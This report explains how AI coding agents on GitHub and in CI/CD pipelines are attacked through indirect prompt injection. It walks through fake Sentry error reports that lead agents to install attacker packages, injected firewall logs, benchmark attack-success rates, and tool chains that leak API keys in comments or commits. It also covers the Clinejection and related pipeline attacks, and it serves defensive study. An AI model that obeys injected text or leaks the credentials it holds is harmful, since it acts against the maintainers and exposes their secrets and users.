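# Security of AI agents that act through developer platforms and APIs

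## How an agent acts on a developer platform

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model until the task ends. On GitHub, a developer platform where programmers store code and organise work on it, each project has a repository. Users report faults by opening an issue, a page with a title, a description and a thread of comments. Contributors propose code changes through a pull request, which a maintainer reviews and merges. Agents now sort issues, review pull requests, run tests and change code, often without anyone approving each step.

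An agent on a developer platform creates a security problem because it reads text that strangers wrote, holds credentials, and acts before a person reviews the action. Older software does each of these things too, but an agent combines them in one program whose next step depends on what it has just read. A sentence in a bug report can therefore affect what a program with write access does.

### One pass of the loop

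A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or contact a server, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, does that for it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the procedure for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Other coding agents work in much the same way.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to the project's README, the file that introduces a repository to visitors. The harness first assembles a prompt containing the vendor's standing instructions, a list of tools with the parameters each one accepts, the working folder, what the agent may write to, and finally the developer's request. It then sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with either a message to the developer, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a structured request such as "use the shell tool to run `cat README.md`",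 the command that prints the file.

When the model requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and sends everything to the model again. Codex resends the full history with each query, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. The text of the README is now part of the model's context, and the model might next make a call to edit the file, then another to check the edit. The loop stops when the model replies with a message that contains no tool call. Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of calls. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

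Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next call, including READMEs, error messages and bug reports from strangers. The prompt labels messages by role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) and marks tool output separately, but how closely the model follows these labels depends on its training. Before running any tool call, the harness can refuse it or send it to someone for approval.

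### API calls, tokens, servers and runners

Suppose now that the agent has read a bug report and needs to ask the reporter for a version number. It can do so through the platform's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from programs. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments* gives the form of the request, which in simplified form looks like this:

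```
POST /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues/1347/comments
Authorization: Bearer YOUR-TOKEN

{"body": "Which version are you running?"}
```

The first line of the request identifies the issue and the operation, the second carries an access token, and the third holds the comment. The token is a string of characters that serves as a login. GitHub checks that it has write permission for issues or for pull requests, then returns code 201 if it has created the comment or 403 if it forbids the request. Because GitHub checks only the token, any program that has it can send the request, and GitHub cannot determine whether a maintainer, a script or a misled agent wrote the comment.

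GitHub creates a new token at the start of each automated job. The token works only on the repository that contains the job's definition, and it expires when the job finishes. On GitHub's own machines, it lasts at most six hours.

The agent could send the request above with a shell command or through an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, such as "read an issue" and "add a comment". It gives the harness a list of these tools with plain-language descriptions, and the harness puts the list into the model's prompt. When the model calls a tool, the harness forwards the call to the server, the server makes the API request, and the harness adds the response to the model's context. The server can keep the token without exposing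 it to the agent.

The limits on a call can also depend on its route. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox (an enforced limit on files and network access) covers only Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers must enforce their own safeguards. The same comment may therefore face different restrictions depending on whether the agent posts it with a shell command or through an MCP server.

Most software projects build and test their code automatically when it changes, and many also release it automatically. This practice is called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), and GitHub's service for it is GitHub Actions. A project stores workflow files in its repository, and each file lists the events that start the workflow and the jobs it runs. The machine that executes a job is called a runner. GitHub supplies a new virtual machine for most hosted runners. A typical job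 copies the repository onto the runner, installs software and runs commands. An agent in a workflow runs as a program on the same machine.

### What separates an agent from a script and from a chat assistant

A script could also respond to new issues, for example by adding the label "needs triage" to each one and posting a standard greeting. Its author fixed the steps in advance, so a reviewer can read the file and list every request the script will make. An agent's workflow file specifies the trigger, the tools and the goal, but the agent chooses the sequence of calls only during the run.

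*Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,248 GitHub Agentic Workflows files from 276 repositories. In this system, developers write the agent's task in prose, and a compiler turns the file into a normal GitHub Actions workflow. Each file begins with settings for the trigger, permissions and tools, followed by instructions in English with a median length of about 560 words. One short workflow, from the project kubestellar/console, starts when someone assigns an issue. If the assignee is GitHub's Copilot agent and the issue has a certain label, the triage agent is to add two more labels and post no comments. The settings cap the number of labels at three, but all the other rules about when to act and when not to are in prose, which the model has to interpret again on every run.

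GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that, by default, everything in a GitHub Actions workflow runs in one trust domain, where processes on the runner share access to secrets and the network. This is convenient and reasonably safe for scripts with known steps. But an agent consumes untrusted input and makes decisions at run time, so GitHub concludes that designers must assume the agent will try to read, write and send things it should not.

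A chat assistant may give bad advice or repeat an attacker's words, but a person reads the answer before anything happens. An agent has already acted by the time a person reads its closing message. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes agents by their ability to keep state and take actions. A model that takes one input and gives one output can be filtered at those two points. An agent keeps state over many steps, plans, and changes its surroundings through tools, and Chu argues that harm can arise from a combination of actions even when the agent had permission to take each one.

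### How many agents run unattended

*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes et al., 2026) provides the best current count of agents in CI/CD. In early October 2026, it searched the workflow histories of about 197,000 active GitHub repositories, each with at least 300 commits (saved changes). It found coding agents in 6,345 repositories (roughly 3%), of which 4,598 still had one at the time of the search. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%. Judging by the workflow files, the agents' main tasks were review (38.4%) and triage (34.4%).

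These numbers come from counting declarations in files, without observing whether the agents ran. Some of these workflows also wait for a person to start the agent. Anthropic's action for GitHub, for example, can either respond when someone mentions the agent in a comment or run immediately with a preset prompt. The count could also be too low, because the search left out small and inactive projects and could miss agents that a workflow starts indirectly. So 3% is a rough figure for a practice that is still uncommon overall but much more common in new projects.

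Agents also run without step-by-step approval on developers' own machines. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, start in a mode that skips permission prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have defaulted to a mode in which an automated classifier, instead of the user, checks each call. These figures come from the vendor and cover one product, and a person still started each session.

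Broader adoption figures are much larger, but they are easy to misread because they don't measure supervision. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 15 to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in mid-October 2025, and according to Anthropic, the share of projects with such activity has more than doubled since late 2025. A trace may be a handful of commits that a developer made with an agent and then read line by line.

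### A triage agent on a public repository

GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) calls triage the "hello world" of agentic workflows, the exercise that everyone tries first. For example, the maintainers of a public repository might set up an agent to deal with new issues. Anyone with an account can open an issue, which starts the workflow. A runner copies the repository and launches the agent. The agent reads the issue, searches the code for the likely cause, and runs shell commands, perhaps to reproduce the fault. It then posts a comment. The maintainers also hope it will fix simple bugs, so its token lets it push (upload) changed code to the repository.

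| | In the triage example | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | The issue and its comments, other issues, the project's files, the output of every command, descriptions of its tools | Anyone with an account, past contributors, authors of the packages that the project installs |
| What it holds | A token that can comment and push, and a key for the model provider's API | The maintainers, who granted the access and pay the bills |
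| What it can change | Comments on issues, code in the repository, files on the runner, and any outside service that the runner can reach | People who read the issue, and people who download and run the code |

GitHub's own versions are more restricted. The triage agent in GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* has read access to issues, a five-minute time limit and a fixed list of seven labels to choose from. The agent in another GitHub example is limited to two comments, and neither agent can push code.

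The looser example is still realistic. Khelifi and colleagues describe a workflow in dotnet/runtime, the home of Microsoft's .NET software, in which an agent reads issues about failed tests, attempts repairs and opens draft pull requests. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of workflows that respond to issues or comments restrict in some way who may start the agent, so the looser example falls in the remaining 15%. Projects have a reason to let anyone start a triage agent, since many of the issues that need sorting on a public project come from outsiders. Only 19% of the workflows that respond to issues or comments explicitly state what their token may do.

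### Platform-level and application-level controls

The maintainers can limit this agent at several points. Some of these limits are platform-level controls, which the operating system, code host, cloud or identity service enforces regardless of what the model outputs. Token permissions are the simplest example. If the maintainers remove the token's write access to the code, GitHub refuses every push made with it, whether the model attempted the push by mistake or because text in the issue steered it to do so (an attack known as prompt injection).

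GitHub builds its agentic workflows on this kind of control. The agent runs in its own container, a walled-off part of the runner. The kernel enforces the container boundaries, and GitHub intends them to hold even if a component inside runs arbitrary code. Separate containers hold the key for the model and the credentials for MCP servers, so a steered agent has no direct access to either.

An application-level control inspects content, such as a prompt, a tool result, a proposed action or a piece of code. A scanner, a second model or a person judges the content, and the control works as often as that judgement is right. Examples include the classifier in Claude Code and the Auto-review feature that OpenAI (2026) describes in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. When Codex requests something outside its sandbox, a second agent receives the planned action with some recent context and can approve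 the action if the risk is low. Inspection can draw distinctions that permissions cannot. A token that allows comments allows all comments, so telling a helpful reply from one that contains a stolen password requires reading the text.

Instructions to the model are weaker than either. Codex adds a message to the prompt that describes the sandbox, but the sandbox would restrict shell commands just as much without it. In the kubestellar file, the cap of three labels is a setting that software applies, while the request to post no comments is written in the prose and depends entirely on the model complying.

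Some controls, especially rules on individual tool calls, fall between the two types. OpenAI uses rules that match the opening words of a shell command. Commands that only list or display pull requests run without approval, while the company can block specific dangerous commands or hold them for review. The harness applies these rules mechanically, so they resemble permissions. But they match only the wording of a command, and its effect can depend on much else, including the files it opens.

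GitHub's "safe outputs" combine fixed limits on an agent's changes with a search of their text. The agent cannot write to the repository directly and can only propose changes, called staged writes. After the agent exits, a separate step discards any kind of change that the workflow's author did not allow and limits the number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run. It then searches the remaining text for secrets and unwanted links. The limits on kind and number apply whatever the text contains, but the search catches only the secrets and links that match its patterns.

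## How text from strangers becomes an action

The triage agent's prompt contains the maintainers' instructions and the text of the issue. The model reads all of it as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts what should come next. If the issue contains an instruction for any automated assistant to change a certain file, the model may produce the tool call for that change. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives in content that the agent fetches, whereas in direct prompt injection the attacker types the text to the model.

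### Why escaping does not work

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A careless website might look up a customer by pasting the visitor's input between two quotation marks in an SQL command. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the quoted text early, and the database runs the rest of the input as part of the command.

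Programmers can prevent this by escaping the quotation mark, which means adding a character that makes the database treat it as part of the name. Better still, they can send the command and the name separately, so the database fixes the meaning of the command before it handles the name. Both methods work because SQL has a formal grammar that defines where a value begins and ends.

In English, no particular character turns a sentence into a command, so there is nothing to escape. The harness can help by putting markers around tool output and removing any copies of those markers from the incoming text, which stops a stranger from forging a message from the maintainers. But the markers don't change the meaning of the text between them, and the model has learned from its training to respond to requests.

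The agent also cannot ignore what strangers write. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent needs a search result to locate the file, but the same result might also contain a request to send a copy to someone else. Using the file's location fills in a detail of the user's request, while sending the extra copy adds an action the user never requested.

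Bug reports make this distinction harder, because a good report contains instructions for reproducing the fault, and the maintainers want the agent to follow them. A rule against following any instructions in an issue would make the triage agent useless. The agent has to judge which of a stranger's instructions serve the maintainers' purpose, and an attacker can disguise a harmful step as an ordinary one.

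Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, when the usual target was an application that read web pages or emails and answered questions about them. An attacker could steer the application remotely by leaving text where the application would retrieve it. Agents with a shell and a write token have the same weakness, with more serious consequences.

### Where strangers can write

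| Entry point | Who can write it | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Anyone with an account, on most public projects | They start the agent, or the agent finds them in a search |
| Pull request titles, descriptions and changes | Anyone who can propose a change | A review agent reads them at the start of its task |
| README files, code comments, commit messages | Past contributors and authors of installed packages | The agent reads them while it looks for a cause |
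| Instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md | Anyone whose change the maintainers merge, or whose branch the agent works on | The harness may load them as guidance for the project |
| Error reports and logs | Often anyone who can reach the application | The agent reads them through a monitoring service |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever runs the MCP server | The harness puts them in the prompt before the task begins |
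| Tool results | Whoever wrote the data behind the tool | The harness adds them after each call |

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists pull requests, git histories, instruction files and MCP responses among the ways an attacker's text can reach an agent. Instruction files and tool descriptions deserve particular care because the harness presents them as guidance. A malicious tool description can affect the model even if the agent never calls the tool.

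A person who reads an issue before starting the agent may miss the attack, because a web page does not always display everything that the API returns. Underhill (2026) reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's developer platform, could lead agents to sensitive data using the developer's permissions. Limiting who may start an agent is therefore only a partial defence. A trusted maintainer can start it on an issue that a stranger wrote, or on a trusted issue that sends it to a stranger's file.

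### The Sentry case

Error reports are easy to overlook as an entry point because software generates most of them. The service Sentry collects these reports from running applications. Each application sends them with a key called a DSN, which lets its holder submit reports but not read them. Websites include the DSN in the code they send to every visitor's browser, and Sentry documents this as safe. Anyone can therefore copy the key and submit a false report.

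Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) showed how a fake error report could take over a coding agent. Tenet's researchers wrote an error event that imitated Sentry's advice on resolving a fault. The event stayed in Sentry until a developer asked an agent to fix the unresolved errors. The agent fetched it through Sentry's MCP server, treated the false advice as genuine, and ran the recommended command on the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. The command installed a package that the researchers controlled. An attacker in their place could have reached cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

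Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those whose DSN would accept a false report. The count includes organisations with no agent reading the reports, so it is not a count of hijacked companies. The attack had an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, but accounts of that figure differ. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes controlled tests, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* links it to checks on more than 100 real-world targets. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. The attack clearly worked on agents in common use, but 85% is not the chance that any one of the 2,388 organisations would be hijacked.

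Tenet's conclusion that only a control at the agent's runtime can stop this attack seems too strong. NVIDIA's security team recommends blocking network access to arbitrary sites, which could have kept stolen keys on the machine even after the agent accepted the false advice. Tenet also has a commercial interest in its conclusion, because it sells agent security and has released a tool against this attack. The evidence better supports Tenet's narrower point that firewalls and malware scanners missed the attack because each step used access that someone had already granted.

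Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. The Next Web reports that Sentry declined to fix it at the root, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one specific string. Sentry cannot easily tell false reports from real ones, because both arrive with the same key and in the same format. The agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data.

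Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes similar attacks through other services, which Tenet presented in August. Cloudflare's firewall copies a blocked request word for word into its log, so an agent that reviews the log reads the attacker's text. Tenet reported success in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code in this setup. In a variant on Sentry, the service's own AI read a false report and restated the false fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent then acted on it. A label marking the original report as an outsider's would have been of little use by then unless software had copied the label to the summary.

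The August research also came with a claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable, but the accompanying figures show only that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog, a monitoring service. A customer is vulnerable only if it also runs an agent that reads the logs and can act on them.

### How researchers measure resistance

Researchers test an agent by giving it a user's task and placing an injected goal in the content it will read. For the triage agent, the task might be to label an issue, and the injected goal might be to post the contents of a private file as a comment. After the run, the researchers check whether the agent posted the file's contents. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

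The researchers should also measure how much useful work the agent still does. An agent that refuses to read any issue has an attack success rate of zero, but it labels nothing. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) scored both whether the agent completed the user's tasks and whether it carried out the attacker's goals, in simulated settings such as banking and office work. Fixed tests like this become outdated quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* reported that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning their scores were too close to the limit to show further progress.

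*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with working tools instead of simulated ones. Its test system, GrantBox, connects an agent to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for cloud infrastructure, databases, email, files and Git. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. The malicious requests were then reworded to include a plausible reason. The researchers paired each ordinary request with five randomly chosen injections, for a total of 500 attacks per model in each of two modes of operation.

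In the first mode, called ReAct, the agent chooses each call after seeing the previous result, and attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average. In the second, the agent writes a complete plan before it starts, and the average fell to 79.05%. Planning lowered the rate for GPT-5 from 90.2% to 71.2%, presumably because the agent had chosen its steps before it read the injected text. But the rate for Deepseek-v3 rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an agent tied to a plan may handle unexpected situations less well.

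The average attack success rate over all four models and both modes is 84.80%. This is high for attacks that a language model produced automatically, but it is not an estimate of how often attacks succeed against deployed products. Zhang and colleagues tested the models without added defences, whereas a real product may have permission limits, approval steps and filters. The average also combines outcomes of very different severity, from mislabelled tasks to deleted data, and the agents were somewhat more likely to stop and ask for confirmation when the damage looked irreversible. The four models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and Deepseek-v3) are also older than those that developers now offer.

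Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are easier to manipulate because they follow complex instructions better. Four models are too few to establish this, and their ranking by attack success rate depends on the mode. Deepseek-v3 had the lowest rate in ReAct and the highest with planning.

### Results for newer models

Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Most of these results come from a company's own tests with its own attacks, so a percentage in one card usually cannot stand beside a percentage in another. An exception is a benchmark of indirect prompt injection from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on this benchmark for several companies' models, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them:

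| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Its successor, Opus 5.5, came out in September 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Anthropic published these comparisons, in which it came out ahead, but an outside company designed the benchmark.

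Gray Swan has since published its own results, including for Google's newest models, in a public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model that anyone can download and run, had the worst rate, at 94.3%. The tracker and Anthropic's card may have used different attacks, so Argon's 2.3% and the 2.0% for Opus 5 do not show which is safer. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% within the tracker is large enough that a maintainer who switches the triage agent to a cheaper model could lose most of its resistance to injection without changing anything else.

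Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded much less often in OpenAI's own tests than in Gray Swan's benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, after an August update to the card, the success rates were about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for indirect attacks. Both results can be right, because the 3.77% is an average over attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, while the 20.0% in the table is the rate of success within 15 attempts at a different test. OpenAI claims that the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks, but these are attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules, so the claim is little evidence of how the model handles text that a stranger hides in an issue.

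Results also vary with what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. A good result from a coding test therefore doesn't show that an agent is secure when it also uses a browser.

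The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the model will face, the result would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers do not choose at random, so the true rate could be higher.

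### What repetition does to a small percentage

A low success rate can still add up if the attacker is able to try many times. Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability *p* and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a 1% chance and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For 0.2%, the single-attempt figure for Opus 5, it gives about 18%. Only injected texts count as attempts, so an agent that reads 100 genuine bug reports has faced none. But on a public repository, an attacker can open another issue with almost no effort, and so largely controls the number of attempts, *n*.

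The attempts are rarely independent in practice. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that older model of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The gap is probably because some test scenarios are easy to attack while others resist almost everything, so the later attempts are mostly against the difficult ones. In the extreme case, if an attack always works in 1% of setups and never in the rest, repeating it in the same setup does not raise its success rate.

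Many repositories run the same model with nearly the same workflow, so a text that works on one will probably work on others. One hundred attacks with an average success rate of 1% still produce one expected success, but usually none succeed and occasionally many succeed at once.

Attackers and maintainers can also change the odds between attempts. If a triage agent posts public comments, an attacker can see how it responded and improve the next attempt. Maintainers who notice the first attempt can block the account or switch off the agent. The 63% figure therefore illustrates how fast small risks accumulate, and a forecast for a particular repository would need to account for all these factors.

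### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to train models to distinguish text they should obey from text they shouldn't. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* summarises three approaches. Instruction hierarchy trains a model to give some sources priority over others, so that a developer's instruction outranks one in a tool result. StruQ puts the prompt and the data in separate, marked channels and relies on a model trained to take instructions only from the prompt channel. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, pairing each injected prompt with one answer that does the user's task and one that does the attacker's, and training the model to make the first more likely.

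These methods need a supply of realistic attacks. To produce them, OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. Before releasing a model widely, OpenAI can correct the weaknesses that GPT-Red finds in it.

Newer models resist injection better, at least in Anthropic's case. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in injection resistance than in any other area of agent safety. The published results do not show how much of this improvement came from training models to rank their instructions. The evidence for OpenAI is mixed. The 0.05% failure rate on direct attacks comes from attacks that GPT-Red generated, and a model may do better against an attacker that its developer built to train it. On Gray Swan's benchmark,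 GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, although those results came out before OpenAI's August update.

Training can make a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but it cannot rule this out. It works best against attacks that resemble those used in training, and attackers adapt. Zico Kolter, co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models treat as genuine instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

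Developers therefore put other defences around the trained model. Anthropic tested such defences in its browser extension, using an automated attacker that could adapt over 100 attempts in each test environment. With the model alone, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's first set of safeguards reduced this to 7.6%, and an improved set reduced it to 1.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 13.8% to 1.9%, so the weaker model with the improved safeguards did better than the stronger model without them.

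## How permitted calls combine into a forbidden result

Some injections get past even trained models with added safeguards, so maintainers have to plan for one that works. The damage then depends on what the agent can do next, and each call can look normal on its own. Suppose the maintainers allow the triage agent to post comments and to print the runner's settings, as developers often do when a build fails. If the settings include the model provider's API key and the agent copies them into a comment, the key becomes public.

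Tool chaining means using the result of one tool call as the input or reason for the next. Agents need it for almost everything, including finding a file and then opening it. This is risky because platforms usually check calls one at a time. When an agent posts a comment, GitHub checks the token on the request but has no record of where the text came from. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a related point about business systems: a valid credential may give an agent access without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

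### Tracing the triage agent's tools

The maintainers can look for dangerous chains by marking which tools bring in text that a stranger could have written, which read private data, and which send data out or change something. The code in this repository is public, so the private data are the token and the model key, both on the runner.

| Tool | Brings in untrusted content | Reads private data | Sends data out or changes state |
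|---|---|---|---|
| Read issues and comments | Yes | No | No |
| Read project files | Yes | No, if it can open only the project's folder | No |
| Run shell commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post a comment | No | No | Yes |
| Push code | No | No | Yes |

To steal a key, an attacker needs a tool that brings their text to the agent, one that reads the key and one that sends it out. The shell can do all three, because a command can download a page, print a key or contact a server. Of the five tools, three can bring in the text, only the shell can read the key and three can send it out, which makes 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 paths. On one path, a stranger's issue leads the agent to print the key in the shell and post it in a comment. On another, text in the source code of an installed package leads the agent to print the key and push it in a commit.

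| Tools available | Ways in | Tools that read private data | Ways out | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| All except comments | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All except code pushes | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All except the shell | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No shell, but the file tool can open any file on the runner | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

An attacker needs only one path, so reducing the number from nine to six achieves little. Removing the shell eliminates all the paths, but the agent can then no longer run the code to reproduce a fault. It can still search for the cause and reply to the reporter. The last row shows that this protection is easily lost if the file tool can reach more than the maintainers assumed.

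The list also has to include what the harness does automatically. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Elad Meged of the security company Novee describes how the harness approves a command because it looks safe, then publishes the output by default. If the harness posts the agent's closing message as a comment, the agent can still leak secrets in that comment after its comment tool is removed.

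Software can do part of this tracing. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions, which are reusable workflow components, and used them to design TaintAWI. This tool traces text from issues, pull requests and comments into agents' prompts and on to the places where it could do harm. Some of these paths run through the agent's output into an ordinary script later in the workflow. They are easy to overlook because the script contains no model and is not listed among the agent's tools.

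### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules rely on this kind of tracing. One concerns the "lethal trifecta", the usual name for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The programmer Simon Willison introduced the name in June 2025 in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, where he warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three.

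Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) followed in October and turned a similar list into a limit. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

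The main strength of both rules is that they don't depend on the model detecting an attack. If the agent cannot access private data, an attacker cannot steal any through injection, even if every attempt succeeds.

The rules are weaker against attackers who want to cause damage. Without the shell, the triage agent cannot reach the keys, so it avoids the lethal trifecta. But it still reads strangers' issues and pushes code, so an attacker could have it delete files or add a flaw to software that other people run. If the maintainers count the repository as a sensitive system, the agent has all three properties in Meta's rule and needs supervision. It has only two, and passes, if they consider only secrets. The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's rule, encourages this more lenient reading by labeling every pair of properties "Safe".

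The trifecta is a precondition for stealing private data through prompt injection, but sabotage requires only a way to inject instructions and something the agent can change. *GitInject* (2026), which tests injection in CI/CD pipelines, therefore overstates the trifecta's role when it calls it the precondition for prompt injection attacks.

Both rules also address attackers, but agents can leak data without one. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. An agent that handles only its own company's files and publishes to GitHub has two of Meta's properties, so it would satisfy Meta's rule but could still leak data this way.

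Marking tools correctly is harder than it looks from the tables above, because the effect of a call depends on what happens to its result. Meged points out that a "read-only" command is not read-only in effect if its output goes to a public channel. An approved website is also not a safe source if an attacker can put content on it.

### What the rules cost

Meta illustrates its rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. These tasks require all three properties because the bot has to read mail from strangers to summarise much of what arrives, search old mail for the context of its replies, and send those replies itself.

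The triage agent faces similar choices:

| What the maintainers give up | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | The agent handles only issues that maintainers wrote, with no outside text in the files it reads | It ignores most of the people who need a reply |
| Private data | The agent works where it cannot reach any keys | It cannot test anything that requires a login |
| Changes and outside communication | The agent writes a private report | A maintainer has to apply each label and post each reply |
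| Unattended operation | The agent keeps all its tools, and a person approves its actions | Issues wait for approval, and the reviewer may miss an attack |

For a public repository, removing the private data would probably interfere least with the agent's work, since sorting an issue rarely requires a password. The maintainers would still have to limit code pushes to prevent sabotage. Removing private data is harder for a company's support agent, which answers questions using the same customer records it must protect. There seems to be no published measurement of how much useful work agents lose under either rule, so these comparisons are estimates based on the tasks themselves.

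GitHub's staged writes are a compromise that narrows the way out without closing it, because the permitted kinds of change still go through.

### Three cases from real pipelines

In 2026, researchers published three sets of attacks that used such chains against agents in CI/CD pipelines. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection*, published on 9 February, described the first, against the triage agent of Cline, an open-source coding tool with about five million installs. In April, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) reported attacks that Guan had developed, partly with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, against three vendors' agents. In August, Meged presented Novee's findings on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) summarises the vendors' responses.

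| | Clinejection | Comment and Control | Novee's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The title of an issue, which anyone could open | Pull request titles, issues and comments | Issues, pull requests and files in the repository |
| Authority held | A shell, a restricted GitHub token, a model API key and access to a shared cache | API keys and GitHub tokens on the runner | The runner's repository token and the workflow's secrets |
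| Way out | Saved packages that the release workflow loaded | Public comments, job logs and a commit | Published output, web requests and files that later stages loaded |
| Result | A route to the release credentials, and later an unauthorised release | Stolen credentials in demonstrations | Code execution and stolen credentials in demonstrations |
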